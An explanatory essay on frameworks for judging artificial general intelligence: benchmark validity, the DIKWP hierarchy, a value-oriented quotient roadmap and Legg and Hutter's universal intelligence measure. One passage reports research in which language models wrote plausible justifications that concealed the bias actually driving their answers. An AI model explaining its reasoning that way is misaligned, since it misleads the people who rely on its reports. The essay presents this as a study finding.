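# Frameworks for evaluating artificial general intelligence beyond benchmark scores

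## What a benchmark score can and cannot show about general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general ability, usually compared with a human's. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. The ambition to build AGI goes back at least to the late 1950s, when Newell and colleagues proposed a "General Problem Solver". The term came into common use in the early 2000s.

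*Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, notes that AGI still has no agreed definition and no agreed test. One difficulty is that breadth and level of skill are separate things. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were clumsy but could attempt almost anything, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for much longer than most, would not call a system AGI if it has to take in the whole internet first. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra might have brought AGI, there were plenty of benchmark scores but no shared standard for checking the claim.

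### How answers become a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, works roughly like this. The model is given a problem, such as working out how many rolls a baker has left after filling 4 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 30. A script compares the model's final number with the stored answer, 18, and gives one point for an exact match and none otherwise. The benchmark score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

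*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates three parts of a mathematics benchmark: the task (answering word problems), the metric (exact match) and the phenomenon ("multi-step mathematical reasoning"). Psychologists would call the phenomenon a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly, so testers have to infer it from performance.

The 90% score is itself uncertain, because the 100 questions are only a sample of those the designers could have written. The standard error of a score s on n questions is about √(s(1 − s)/n), which here is 3 percentage points. The 95% range therefore runs from about 84% to 96%, and another model that scores 93% may be no better.

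### From "90%" to "generally intelligent"

A claim of general intelligence requires more than that score. The model has to do as well on new questions of the same kind, and its success has to come from reasoning. That reasoning has to work on tasks that look nothing like maths problems, and on enough of them to count as general.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that a chain of inferences may still fail when there is good evidence for each step. Suppose one study tests a model on legal questions with the relevant text supplied, and another tests memos that lawyers have reviewed. Both may be sound studies of "legal reasoning", but they differ in system, cases and outcome, so the first result does not support the second. This gap has had practical consequences. Vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) based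 on how the tools were built, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds also borrows a problem about induction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A high score on legal questions fits the descriptions "reasons well about law" and "recognizes patterns in questions from familiar sources" equally well. The results expected under the two descriptions are the same for every item in the test and differ only on a different sort of task, so adding more items of the same sort cannot show which description is correct.

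### The argument against "general" benchmarks

Early benchmarks had more modest uses. In the 1960s, buyers ran standard programs on several computers to choose between them. In the 1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at the US defence research agency DARPA promoted a common format for AI research, in which teams competed using public training data and a neutral party scored the results. The tasks were practical and narrow, such as speech recognition and translation.

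Many researchers treated ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, as measures of visual or linguistic ability in general. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its model DeBERTa had passed the human score on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to using benchmarks to measure general ability. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is "The Carrot Room"), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper argues that benchmarks are similarly arbitrary and limited. GLUE's tasks came from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and were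 filtered largely by licensing, format and room for improvement. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and 1% from China. The paper argues that adding more tasks would not solve the problem. It recommends that benchmarks test concrete, well-scoped tasks and that researchers study broad abilities by other means, such as analysing errors or building test items systematically.

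The limited number of tasks in a benchmark is a weaker objection than the lack of a defined population to sample them from. A poll of a thousand people can represent a country because the pollster knows which population to sample. GLUE's creators had no account of everything that language understanding includes, so their handful of tasks could not be a fair sample of it. This objection applies with more force to general intelligence, which covers far more than language.

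### Where the inference breaks

Narrow sampling limits what a score can show even when a benchmark does not claim to measure something as broad as general intelligence. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues observe that an AIME score would therefore not predict how a model handles large numbers.

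Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. Models did significantly worse on new questions that researchers wrote in the style of GSM8K, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from memorization. Developers can also make a test less informative without any leak, by keeping whichever training methods raise the score. One remedy is a held-out set of questions that the test's owners keep secret. Held-out sets can still contain bad questions, which are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken.

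A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, the threshold for "high" saturation.

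That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. It uses the square root of that number to keep very large test sets from dominating. If the top five models score between 88% and 90% on a 1,000-question test, the index is 0.94, or "very high", but it would be 0.13, or "low", if the formula used the full 1,000. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change across their data, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order barely changed. They also found no benefit from secret test questions, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them.

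AI may saturate a test because it has mastered the task. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The model had already helped to solve open problems in the field. It is reasonable to read this as mastery of mathematics, but the other steps towards general intelligence remain.

A score can also have low construct validity, which is the degree to which it reflects the property the test is meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this can happen. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran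 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests. The average correlation was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish for recent commercial releases.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts performance on other tasks. The research group Epoch AI tested this using its own office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models by the standards used for staff. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had submitted it. A later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found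 that no model met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's combined benchmark index. The models that led in October were also at or near the top of that index. On these tasks, which all come from one small organisation, benchmarks were therefore better at predicting which models would lead than whether their work would be good enough.

### Comparing machines with people

Many AGI claims rest on a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks. A fair comparison needs measurement invariance, which means the test has to measure the same property in both groups. Personality questionnaires, for example, usually include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one tend to reject the other. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological instruments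 to 56 language models. Scores on the oppositely worded items correlated negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively in the models (0.61 to 0.81). The models largely agreed with whatever statement they were given, so a "talkative" score meant something different for them than for people.

These were questionnaires, which don't have right answers as maths problems do, so the finding does not apply directly to tests of ability, but the same worry does. A person who passes a bar exam can probably also follow a client's story and notice a missing document, because those abilities usually come together in people, but we cannot assume that they do in a language model. Perfect invariance may be too much to ask, however, since the survey index behind *GYROval* does not meet that condition even between countries.

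### Getting the same number twice

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test on the same system gives the same score. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so results vary from run to run. Ruby on Rails (2026), a toolkit for building websites, has a coding benchmark that runs each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 completed around 95% of tasks in preliminary runs but did worse in the official one, which the toolkit's developers attributed to bad luck. A reliable test can still be invalid, just as a bathroom scale can read five kilos too heavy every morning.

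The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. It sets the prompt, memory, tools and number of attempts, so changing it can change the result even when the model stays the same. Desai and colleagues, whose prompts had no worked examples, compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study whose prompts included them. The results agreed fairly well on ten shared benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74. The average was 0.25 on four others, where a script checked free-text answers for an exact match. Only three models appeared in both studies, so both figures are rough.

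A result is reproducible if other people can obtain it from the published method and materials. Results for commercial models can be hard to reproduce even a few weeks later. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5, the model scored 54.8% on the software benchmark APEX-SWE, about ten points below its June debut. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the main change was a new safety filter that passed blocked requests to an older model. Anyone who then repeated the June test under the same model name would have been testing a different system. Missing documentation can also prevent others from checking a result. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of eight benchmarks Epoch AI reviewed, one passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information for a verdict.

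### How common the weaknesses are

Bean and colleagues did the largest review so far of how benchmark designers handle validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching for the keyword "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189. The team then used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to narrow the set to 522, after comparing its choices with human ones on 50 papers. Finally, 29 experts read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

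One expert coded each paper using a questionnaire about its phenomenon, task, metric and claims. A second expert did the same for 46 randomly chosen papers. Agreement between the experts, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate, so small differences between the percentages deserve little weight.

| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they set out to measure | 78.2% |
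| Gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
| Compared results using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned a contested phenomenon, one with several competing meanings or no clear one. That leaves only about four papers in ten with a definition that most researchers would accept. The 16.0% figure for uncertainty estimates is the most damaging, because without such an estimate a reader cannot tell whether a lead is due to chance.

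*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it draws on this review to call many benchmarks "largely useless". A test may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues used GSM8K as an example and judged it generally valid for grade-school maths, but objected to extending the result to "logical reasoning". The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and everything after 2024.

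### What ordinary benchmarks do well

Defenders of benchmarks usually start with convenience. A benchmark is easy to run once it exists, and it tests every system on the same questions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can check a developer's numbers. When speech and translation researchers adopted shared tests in the 1980s, they went from evaluating their experiments about twice a year to evaluating them every hour. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that even Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks and considers them fundamentally broken, thinks they can be fixed.

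A more interesting defence is that benchmarks of ability tend to agree. In the data of Desai and colleagues, a model that ranked high on one reasoning test usually ranked high on others, and about as high on tests of knowledge. Assuming separate traits for reasoning and knowledge, instead of a single trait, improved their predictions of individual answers by only 0.011 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All these tests may therefore measure one broad ability, and a score on any of them may be a fair guide to it. Researchers look for such shared dimensions with a statistical method called factor analysis.

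Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, but this does not by itself show that the benchmarks measure a single general ability. Among schoolchildren of different ages, reading and arithmetic scores rise together even though they measure different skills. Larger and newer models may likewise improve at many separate skills at once. Some of the agreement also comes from the form of the tests. Across the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The correlations also cover only existing benchmarks, and every model could fail at something that none of them tests.

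Combined scores can hide disagreements as well. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, showed. An ordinary benchmark is good evidence about its own kind of task and fair evidence about which model is stronger. For anything as broad as AGI, a test needs an argument behind it, and four questions bring that argument into the open:

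1. **Definition.** What does the framework take general intelligence to be? Without an answer, no set of tasks can be a fair sample of it.
2. **Test.** How does the framework turn that definition into tasks and a score, and what else could produce the same score?
3. **Evidence.** What supports the reading of the score? Useful evidence includes forecasts of performance on other tasks and, where people are the yardstick, signs that the test measures the same thing in them.
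4. **Reproducibility.** Could someone outside the original team obtain the same result, with the same version of the model, the same harness and the same questions?

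## A test built on data, information, knowledge, wisdom and purpose

The data-information-knowledge-wisdom hierarchy (DIKW) sorts what people know into four levels, which textbooks usually draw as a pyramid with data at the bottom and wisdom at the top. It comes from information science, and management courses taught it long before language models existed. Yucong Duan of Hainan University in China and colleagues have added a fifth level, purpose, and use the resulting DIKWP model as a theory of AI, a design method and a basis for testing language models.

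An exact-match score on GSM8K shows that an answer is wrong but not why. A test built on levels could distinguish a model that misread the facts from one that understood them but solved a problem other than the user's.

### The four original levels

The systems theorist Russell Ackoff gave the hierarchy its best-known form in *From Data to Wisdom* (1989). For Ackoff, data are symbols that stand for the properties of things and events. Information is data processed to answer questions such as who, when and how many. Knowledge answers "how to" questions. Wisdom is judgement about what is worth doing. Ackoff also had a level called understanding, which answered "why" questions, but most later versions dropped it. He thought computers could produce everything up to understanding but would never produce wisdom.

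Ackoff arrived at the DIKW levels by reflection, and they have not been checked against data as psychologists' hierarchies of human abilities have. Psychologists built those hierarchies from the test scores of large numbers of people and could use new scores to find boundaries they had drawn in the wrong place.

### Purpose as the fifth level

*Swarm Differential Privacy for Purpose Driven Data-Information-Knowledge-Wisdom Architecture* (2021) introduced purpose as whatever links the other levels together. The same data can mean different things depending on the purpose. In the paper's example, a computer is a tool for computing if the purpose is to compute, but it can serve as a chopping board if the purpose is to cut food.

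Duan gave plain definitions of all five levels in a call for papers, Applied Sciences' *Purpose-Driven Data–Information–Knowledge–Wisdom (DIKWP)-Based Artificial General Intelligence Models and Applications*, which closed in March 2024. The table applies these definitions to a request someone makes to an AI assistant at ten in the morning. Their mother is coming for lunch at one, the 1.8 kg chicken is still frozen, and they don't know what to do.

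| Level | Meaning | In the request |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Recorded facts or values | 10:00, 13:00, 1.8 kg, frozen |
| Information | Facts organized in a meaningful way | There are three hours to cook a whole frozen chicken |
| Knowledge | Understanding that comes from learning or experience | It would take about a day to thaw in the fridge, but it can go into the oven frozen if it cooks about 50% longer |
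| Wisdom | Use of knowledge and good judgement to make sound decisions | Roasting it now is safe but leaves little time to spare, and thawing it on a warm counter is risky |
| Purpose | The aim behind an action | The point is a pleasant lunch with a parent, so pasta would do |

In the call for papers, Duan also describes language models as "data-centered" and argues that they cannot deal with individual cases because they have no model of a person's subjective purpose. On this view, general intelligence requires all five levels and the ability to move between them, with purpose giving the direction. The call includes no experiment to support this claim, and language models have improved greatly since it closed.

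### The 25 conversions

In DIKWP, any level can be converted into any other, so the model is closer to a network than a pyramid. The possible conversions are the ordered pairs in L × L, where L = {D, I, K, W, P}, which gives 5 × 5 = 25. Ten go up the hierarchy, ten go down, and five stay on the same level.

*Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI* (2026), a paper from Hainan University, describes what conversions in each direction typically do. Upward conversions fill gaps by adding context, as when the assistant turns two clock times into "three hours". Downward conversions turn goals into requirements and can settle conflicts between details. For instance, because lunch has to be ready at one, the assistant needs to know whether the oven is free (purpose to information). Conversions within a level remove noise and ambiguity, such as changing four pounds into 1.8 kg. Duan's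 group calls incomplete, inconsistent and imprecise content "3-No" problems and uses the conversions to repair them.

The group has also matched the conversions with TRIZ, a Soviet method for solving engineering problems. In *DIKWP-TRIZ*, Wu and Duan assigned one or more of TRIZ's 40 "inventive principles" to each of the 25 pairs. Some of the matches require considerable interpretation. For example, "composite materials" becomes combining several data sources to reach a judgement, and "accelerated oxidation" becomes retiring goals early when they no longer make sense. *Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI* describes the mapping as a heuristic for designers, which assigns a principle to a pair if it could plausibly carry out the conversion. The paper also states that covering all 25 pairs does not prove that the framework covers all human reasoning. DIKWP-TRIZ is therefore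 a method for generating ideas, not evidence that the conversions are real components of intelligence.

Someone writing a DIKWP test has one advantage over GLUE's creators, because the grid of 25 conversions sets out what the test should cover. But a single conversion can include very different tasks. "Data to information" covers both reading a clock and working out from a radar trace what kind of aircraft is approaching, so a score for that conversion depends on which tasks the test writer happened to choose.

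The grid also requires many questions. A test of 100 questions, spread evenly, would have four per conversion. If a model got two of the four right, the standard error would be 25 percentage points, too large to conclude much about any single conversion. Totals for whole levels would be more precise but would lose the detail that made the grid attractive.

### What "white-box" means

Duan's group has described its evaluations as "white-box" since at least 2023, when Tang, Duan and colleagues used the term in a conference paper, *DIKWP Artificial Consciousness White Box Measurement Standards Framework Design and Practice*. In software engineering, a black-box tester sees only a program's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tester can also read its code. The equivalent for a language model would be examining its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers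 it computes while producing an answer).

*面向人机融合的DIKWP应用进展*, a Chinese-language review of DIKWP's applications, presents the framework as a way to make an AI system's decisions less opaque by showing how the system gets from a person's intentions to what it expresses. *Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI* describes a design for this in which software around the language model breaks a task into labelled conversions and logs each one in a "trace graph" that people can audit later. A reader of the log could see that the assistant went from data to information to a decision without considering the purpose of the lunch. The log would not show how the language model produced the text at each step.

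An ordinary commercial model has no parts labelled data, information, knowledge, wisdom or purpose. Outside evaluators cannot inspect GPT-6 Astra's weights, so they can only run a black-box test, asking it questions and using a detailed marking scheme to sort the answers by level.

Asking the model to write out its data, information and so on would not solve this, because a written explanation is another output. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, including when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. An evaluator who marked those justifications level by level would not have been marking the reasoning that produced the answers.

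Models with downloadable weights allow a stricter white-box test. Researchers could look for a pattern in the activations that encodes the user's aim, change that pattern, and check whether the advice changes with it. If changing "lunch with mother" to "photograph of a roast chicken" inside the model removed the pasta suggestion, that would be evidence that the model represents purpose and uses it.

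*Computer Architecture and Chip Design for DIKWP Artificial Consciousness* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses "artificial consciousness" for AI systems that are explainable, trustworthy and responsible, and whose actions are consistent with their thoughts. A high "consciousness level" in these evaluations would, in this sense, be a claim about good behaviour. Most people who ask whether a machine is conscious want to know whether it feels anything. A system could meet this definition without feeling anything, and a system with feelings could fail it by being unreliable.

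### The missing results

Duan's group has produced evaluation reports since 2025, including some that rate the "consciousness level" of language models. No readily available account, in English or Chinese, gives the number of questions, the modules they fall into, the models tested, the scoring rules and the results. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a model's rating reflects its abilities, the choice of questions or lenient scoring.

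Duan, Gong and Tang (2025), in *基于 DIKWP 语义数学的大模型数学能力 元分析与评测*, also used the group's "semantic mathematics" to evaluate the mathematical ability of large models. The index ScienceGate lists no citations of this report, but that is weak evidence of neglect, since the index files it under military technology and aerospace engineering. More significantly, the report has the type of identifier that ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, issues for files its members upload, so the identifier is no sign of peer review.

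The group's journal papers are easier to find, but they mostly propose systems. *Bidirectional Semantic Communication Between Humans and Machines* (2025) applies DIKWP to communication between people and AI. Guo and Duan's *DIKWP+BUG Architecture for Purpose-Aware Cognitive Computing* proposes a reference architecture for systems that must make decisions under uncertainty. *Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI* compares its design with a standard language model, but only through qualitative case analyses. It leaves quantitative benchmarking to future work and refers to experiments that will be possible "once a prototype exists".

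As a result, there is no evidence yet that DIKWP scores predict anything. A useful study would give the test to a few dozen models and check whether their wisdom scores predict how well they do on, say, Epoch AI's office tasks. The wisdom scores would also have to predict this better than an ordinary combined index does. Otherwise they might only reflect that stronger models do better at almost everything, as in the data of Desai and colleagues.

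Researchers outside the group have shown some interest in the scheme. *Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI* cites a study of sustainable manufacturing by other researchers who use the DIKWP label. Their version changes the scheme's most distinctive part: the P emphasizes "Practice", a stage in which people carry out a plan and learn from the outcome. No outside team appears to have repeated any of the group's evaluations.

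### Whether two raters would agree

A test that sorts answers into levels depends on different raters, whether people or other AI systems, sorting them the same way, and the definitions of the levels make this difficult. The call for papers from Applied Sciences defines information as an organized collection of "data or knowledge", so information can include knowledge, which is supposed to be the level above it. It defines wisdom as the ability to make sound decisions. *Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI* defines wisdom as "higher-order insight", such as ethical and social understanding, and knowledge as information that someone has applied, in the form of rules or models.

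Suppose the assistant replies, "Put it in the oven now and allow an extra 45 minutes." One rater sees a cooking rule applied to a case and marks the reply as knowledge, while another sees a sound decision under time pressure and marks it as wisdom. Both can cite a definition from the group's publications. A third might argue for purpose, because the reply is meant to have lunch ready by one.

This disagreement is much older than language models. The information scientist Chaim Zins asked an international panel of scholars to define the first three levels, and *Conceptual Approaches for Defining Data, Information, and Knowledge* (2007) documents 130 definitions from 45 of them.

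Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of cases on which the raters agree and c is the share expected by chance. If two raters sort 100 answers into five levels, use each level equally often and agree on 60 answers, then p is 0.6, c is 0.2 and κ is 0.5, which is close to the agreement between Bean and colleagues' experts. A DIKWP evaluation could show how consistent its marking is with little extra work, by having two people mark the same answers independently and publishing the kappa along with the answers. Without that figure, readers can't judge whether a gap of a few points between two models could come entirely from the marking.

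Raters would probably agree more easily on how good an answer is than on its level. The raters above might both give the oven advice eight out of ten. A total score could therefore be reliable even if the profile of levels, which is the reason for using DIKWP, was not.

### Inferring purpose from text

Purpose is also hard to test because a conversation with a language model involves several purposes: the user's, the developer's and perhaps the model's own. A test has to specify which one it evaluates.

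Text is good enough for testing whether a model recognizes the user's purpose. The chopping-board example suggests keeping the facts the same and changing the aim. In one version of the request, the user's mother is coming for lunch, and in the other, a photographer is coming at one to take a picture of a roast chicken for a cookbook. Pasta is a good suggestion for the lunch but useless for the photograph. A model has missed the purpose if it suggests pasta in both versions, or if it insists on roasting the chicken in both without mentioning an alternative to the first user. A model would be unlikely to succeed through memorized phrases if the test had a few hundred such pairs on varied subjects, written after the model's training ended.

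The model's own purpose is much harder to infer from its answers, since many purposes lead to the same behaviour. The assistant may suggest pasta because it aims to help, because human raters rewarded short and easy solutions during its training, or because recipes often follow the word "lunch". In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to work out an agent's goals from its behaviour. They proved that any behaviour is compatible with many goals, including the empty goal under which all outcomes are equally good. Observers therefore have to add assumptions to choose between these goals.

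Duan's designs state the purpose explicitly, so evaluators don't have to infer it. In *Bridging Cognitive and Expression Spaces in Creative AI*, a "Purpose controller" uses a written specification of goals and constraints to guide the choice of conversions. But the specification records what the designers want, and a test would still have to establish whether the language model inside the system follows it. The mathematical approach to general intelligence also starts from a stated goal, and then measures only how well the agent achieves it.

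### Frické's criticism of the hierarchy

Some critics reject the hierarchy itself, which would undermine a test based on it even if raters agreed perfectly. The standard criticism, *The Knowledge Pyramid* (2009) by the information scientist Martin Frické, argues that DIKW contains a logical error. According to the pyramid, people obtain information by processing data, and knowledge by processing information. But much of what we know goes beyond any data we could have. "Chicken is safe to eat once it reaches 74°C all the way through" applies to all chickens, present and future, and no finite set of measurements implies it. People propose such general claims and then test them, rather than extracting them from data.

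Frické traces the error to operationalism and inductivism, two outdated ideas in the philosophy of science. Operationalism ties the meaning of a concept to the procedure for measuring it. Inductivism holds that science proceeds by collecting observations and generalizing from them. Frické warns that the pyramid encourages organizations to gather data with no question in mind, hoping it will turn into something useful. He also concludes that information and knowledge are not really separate levels.

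In the frozen chicken example, the model learned the rule about cooking 50% longer in training rather than deriving it from the information in the request. A question meant to test whether a model can convert information into knowledge may therefore test instead whether it already had the knowledge. The difference matters for general intelligence because a model that can only recall rules will get stuck on a problem for which nobody has written a rule.

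DIKWP's defenders have a partial answer to Frické, although they developed the framework for other reasons. Because conversions run in every direction, a system can start from a purpose, work out which information it needs and then look for the data. This addresses the complaint about aimless data collection, but it does not solve the logical problem, because an arrow from information to knowledge does not explain how anyone gets from particular facts to a general rule.

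The best reply is that engineers find the levels useful. *KAG* (2024), which describes a system for giving language models access to specialist knowledge, uses the hierarchy to organize what it stores. Software extracts information from documents, then links and merges it into knowledge. An index connects the levels, so the system can trace a general statement back to its source text. This helps whether or not the hierarchy is philosophically sound.

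*KAG*, however, does not need sharp boundaries between the levels. It describes information and knowledge as a single entity in different forms, which is very close to Frické's conclusion, and the hierarchy in its storage scheme stops at knowledge. The index can still find a statement that the software files on the wrong level, whereas a test that puts an answer on the wrong level produces a wrong score. DIKW's usefulness for organizing documents therefore offers little support for using it to evaluate intelligence.

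### A roadmap that adds value to society

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmark*, also arrange abilities in an order and go beyond technical skill, but they build on tests that already exist. Most of the team works at the telecommunications company China Mobile. Their "anthropomorphic and value-oriented" roadmap surveys more than 200 benchmarks and borrows its labels from human quotients:

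| Quotient | What it covers | Training stage in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| IQ, general intelligence | Reasoning and knowledge of the world | Pre-training on huge amounts of text |
| PQ, professional expertise | Skill at specialized tasks | Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses |
| EQ, alignment | Fit with human values and preferences | Reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers |
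| VQ, value | Economic, social, ethical and environmental effects | None: it concerns the model in use |

Outsiders can check this scheme more easily than DIKWP because many of the benchmarks behind it are public. Wang and colleagues report that IQ and PQ have well-established tests, but that EQ tools often use another AI as the judge, so their results reflect AI preferences more than human ones.

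The link to training stages was a clever idea, but it fits current practice poorly because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to improve reasoning, which the roadmap counts as IQ. Sorting abilities into categories also causes some of the same problems as in DIKWP. *Beyond Benchmark* lists HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, as a test of professional expertise in one passage and of general capability in another. A model that improved at programming would therefore gain IQ or PQ depending on which passage was used to classify the test.

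Unlike the other quotients, VQ covers whether a model is worth using. A hospital choosing an assistant should consider its running costs and electricity use as well as its diagnoses. As a measure of general intelligence, however, VQ mixes properties of the model with properties of its surroundings. If a developer halved its prices, the model's economic value would rise without any change in its abilities.

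## A mathematical measure of achieving goals in many environments

If a test gives an agent a goal, the evaluator does not have to infer one. Legg and Hutter took this approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula. Here an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program, and an environment is whatever it acts in, such as a maze or a game of chess.

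### From a phrase to a formula

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, it is best to guess "one" every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because many agents don't understand instructions, which is also why dog trainers use treats.

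An agent's value in an environment, V, is its expected total reward there. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

The definition covers every computable environment, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate. This gives general intelligence a defined population of tasks, which GLUE did not have for language. Because these environments are infinite in number, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests also rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

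The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has a very high K, since no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so the universal intelligence of an agent π is

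Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ.

Suppose there were only three environments, and each agent either succeeded completely (a value of 1) or failed completely (0):

| Environment | K | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 8 | 0.004 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 0.125 and B scores about 0.035, so A ranks higher even though it succeeds in only one environment. The same weighting gives a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue fails at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learning program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

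The formula does not depend on how an agent works inside. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

If someone finds a 50-bit program that describes an environment, K is at most 50. Showing that K is exactly 50 requires ruling out every shorter program, including those still running without any output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, so no algorithm can calculate K for every environment. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and the agent may interact with each environment forever.

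Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence a definition rather than a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so practical tests look for many particular ones. Randomness shouldn't be defined as passing those tests, because someone could construct a sequence with a pattern that they all miss. Similarly, Legg and Hutter would rather have a sound definition and imperfect tests of it than define intelligence by whatever is easy to measure.

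### The choice of reference machine

K also depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. Choosing one is much like choosing a programming language, since a task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. Suppose a different machine needs five bits for the first environment in the example and three for the second. A's score falls to about 0.031 and B's rises to about 0.129, which puts B ahead even though neither agent has changed.

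The usual defence of K is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever object is being described. That number hardly matters for a very long string, but universal intelligence uses K as an exponent. A change of two bits, as in the example, multiplies or divides an environment's weight by four, and a change of ten bits multiplies or divides it by about a thousand.

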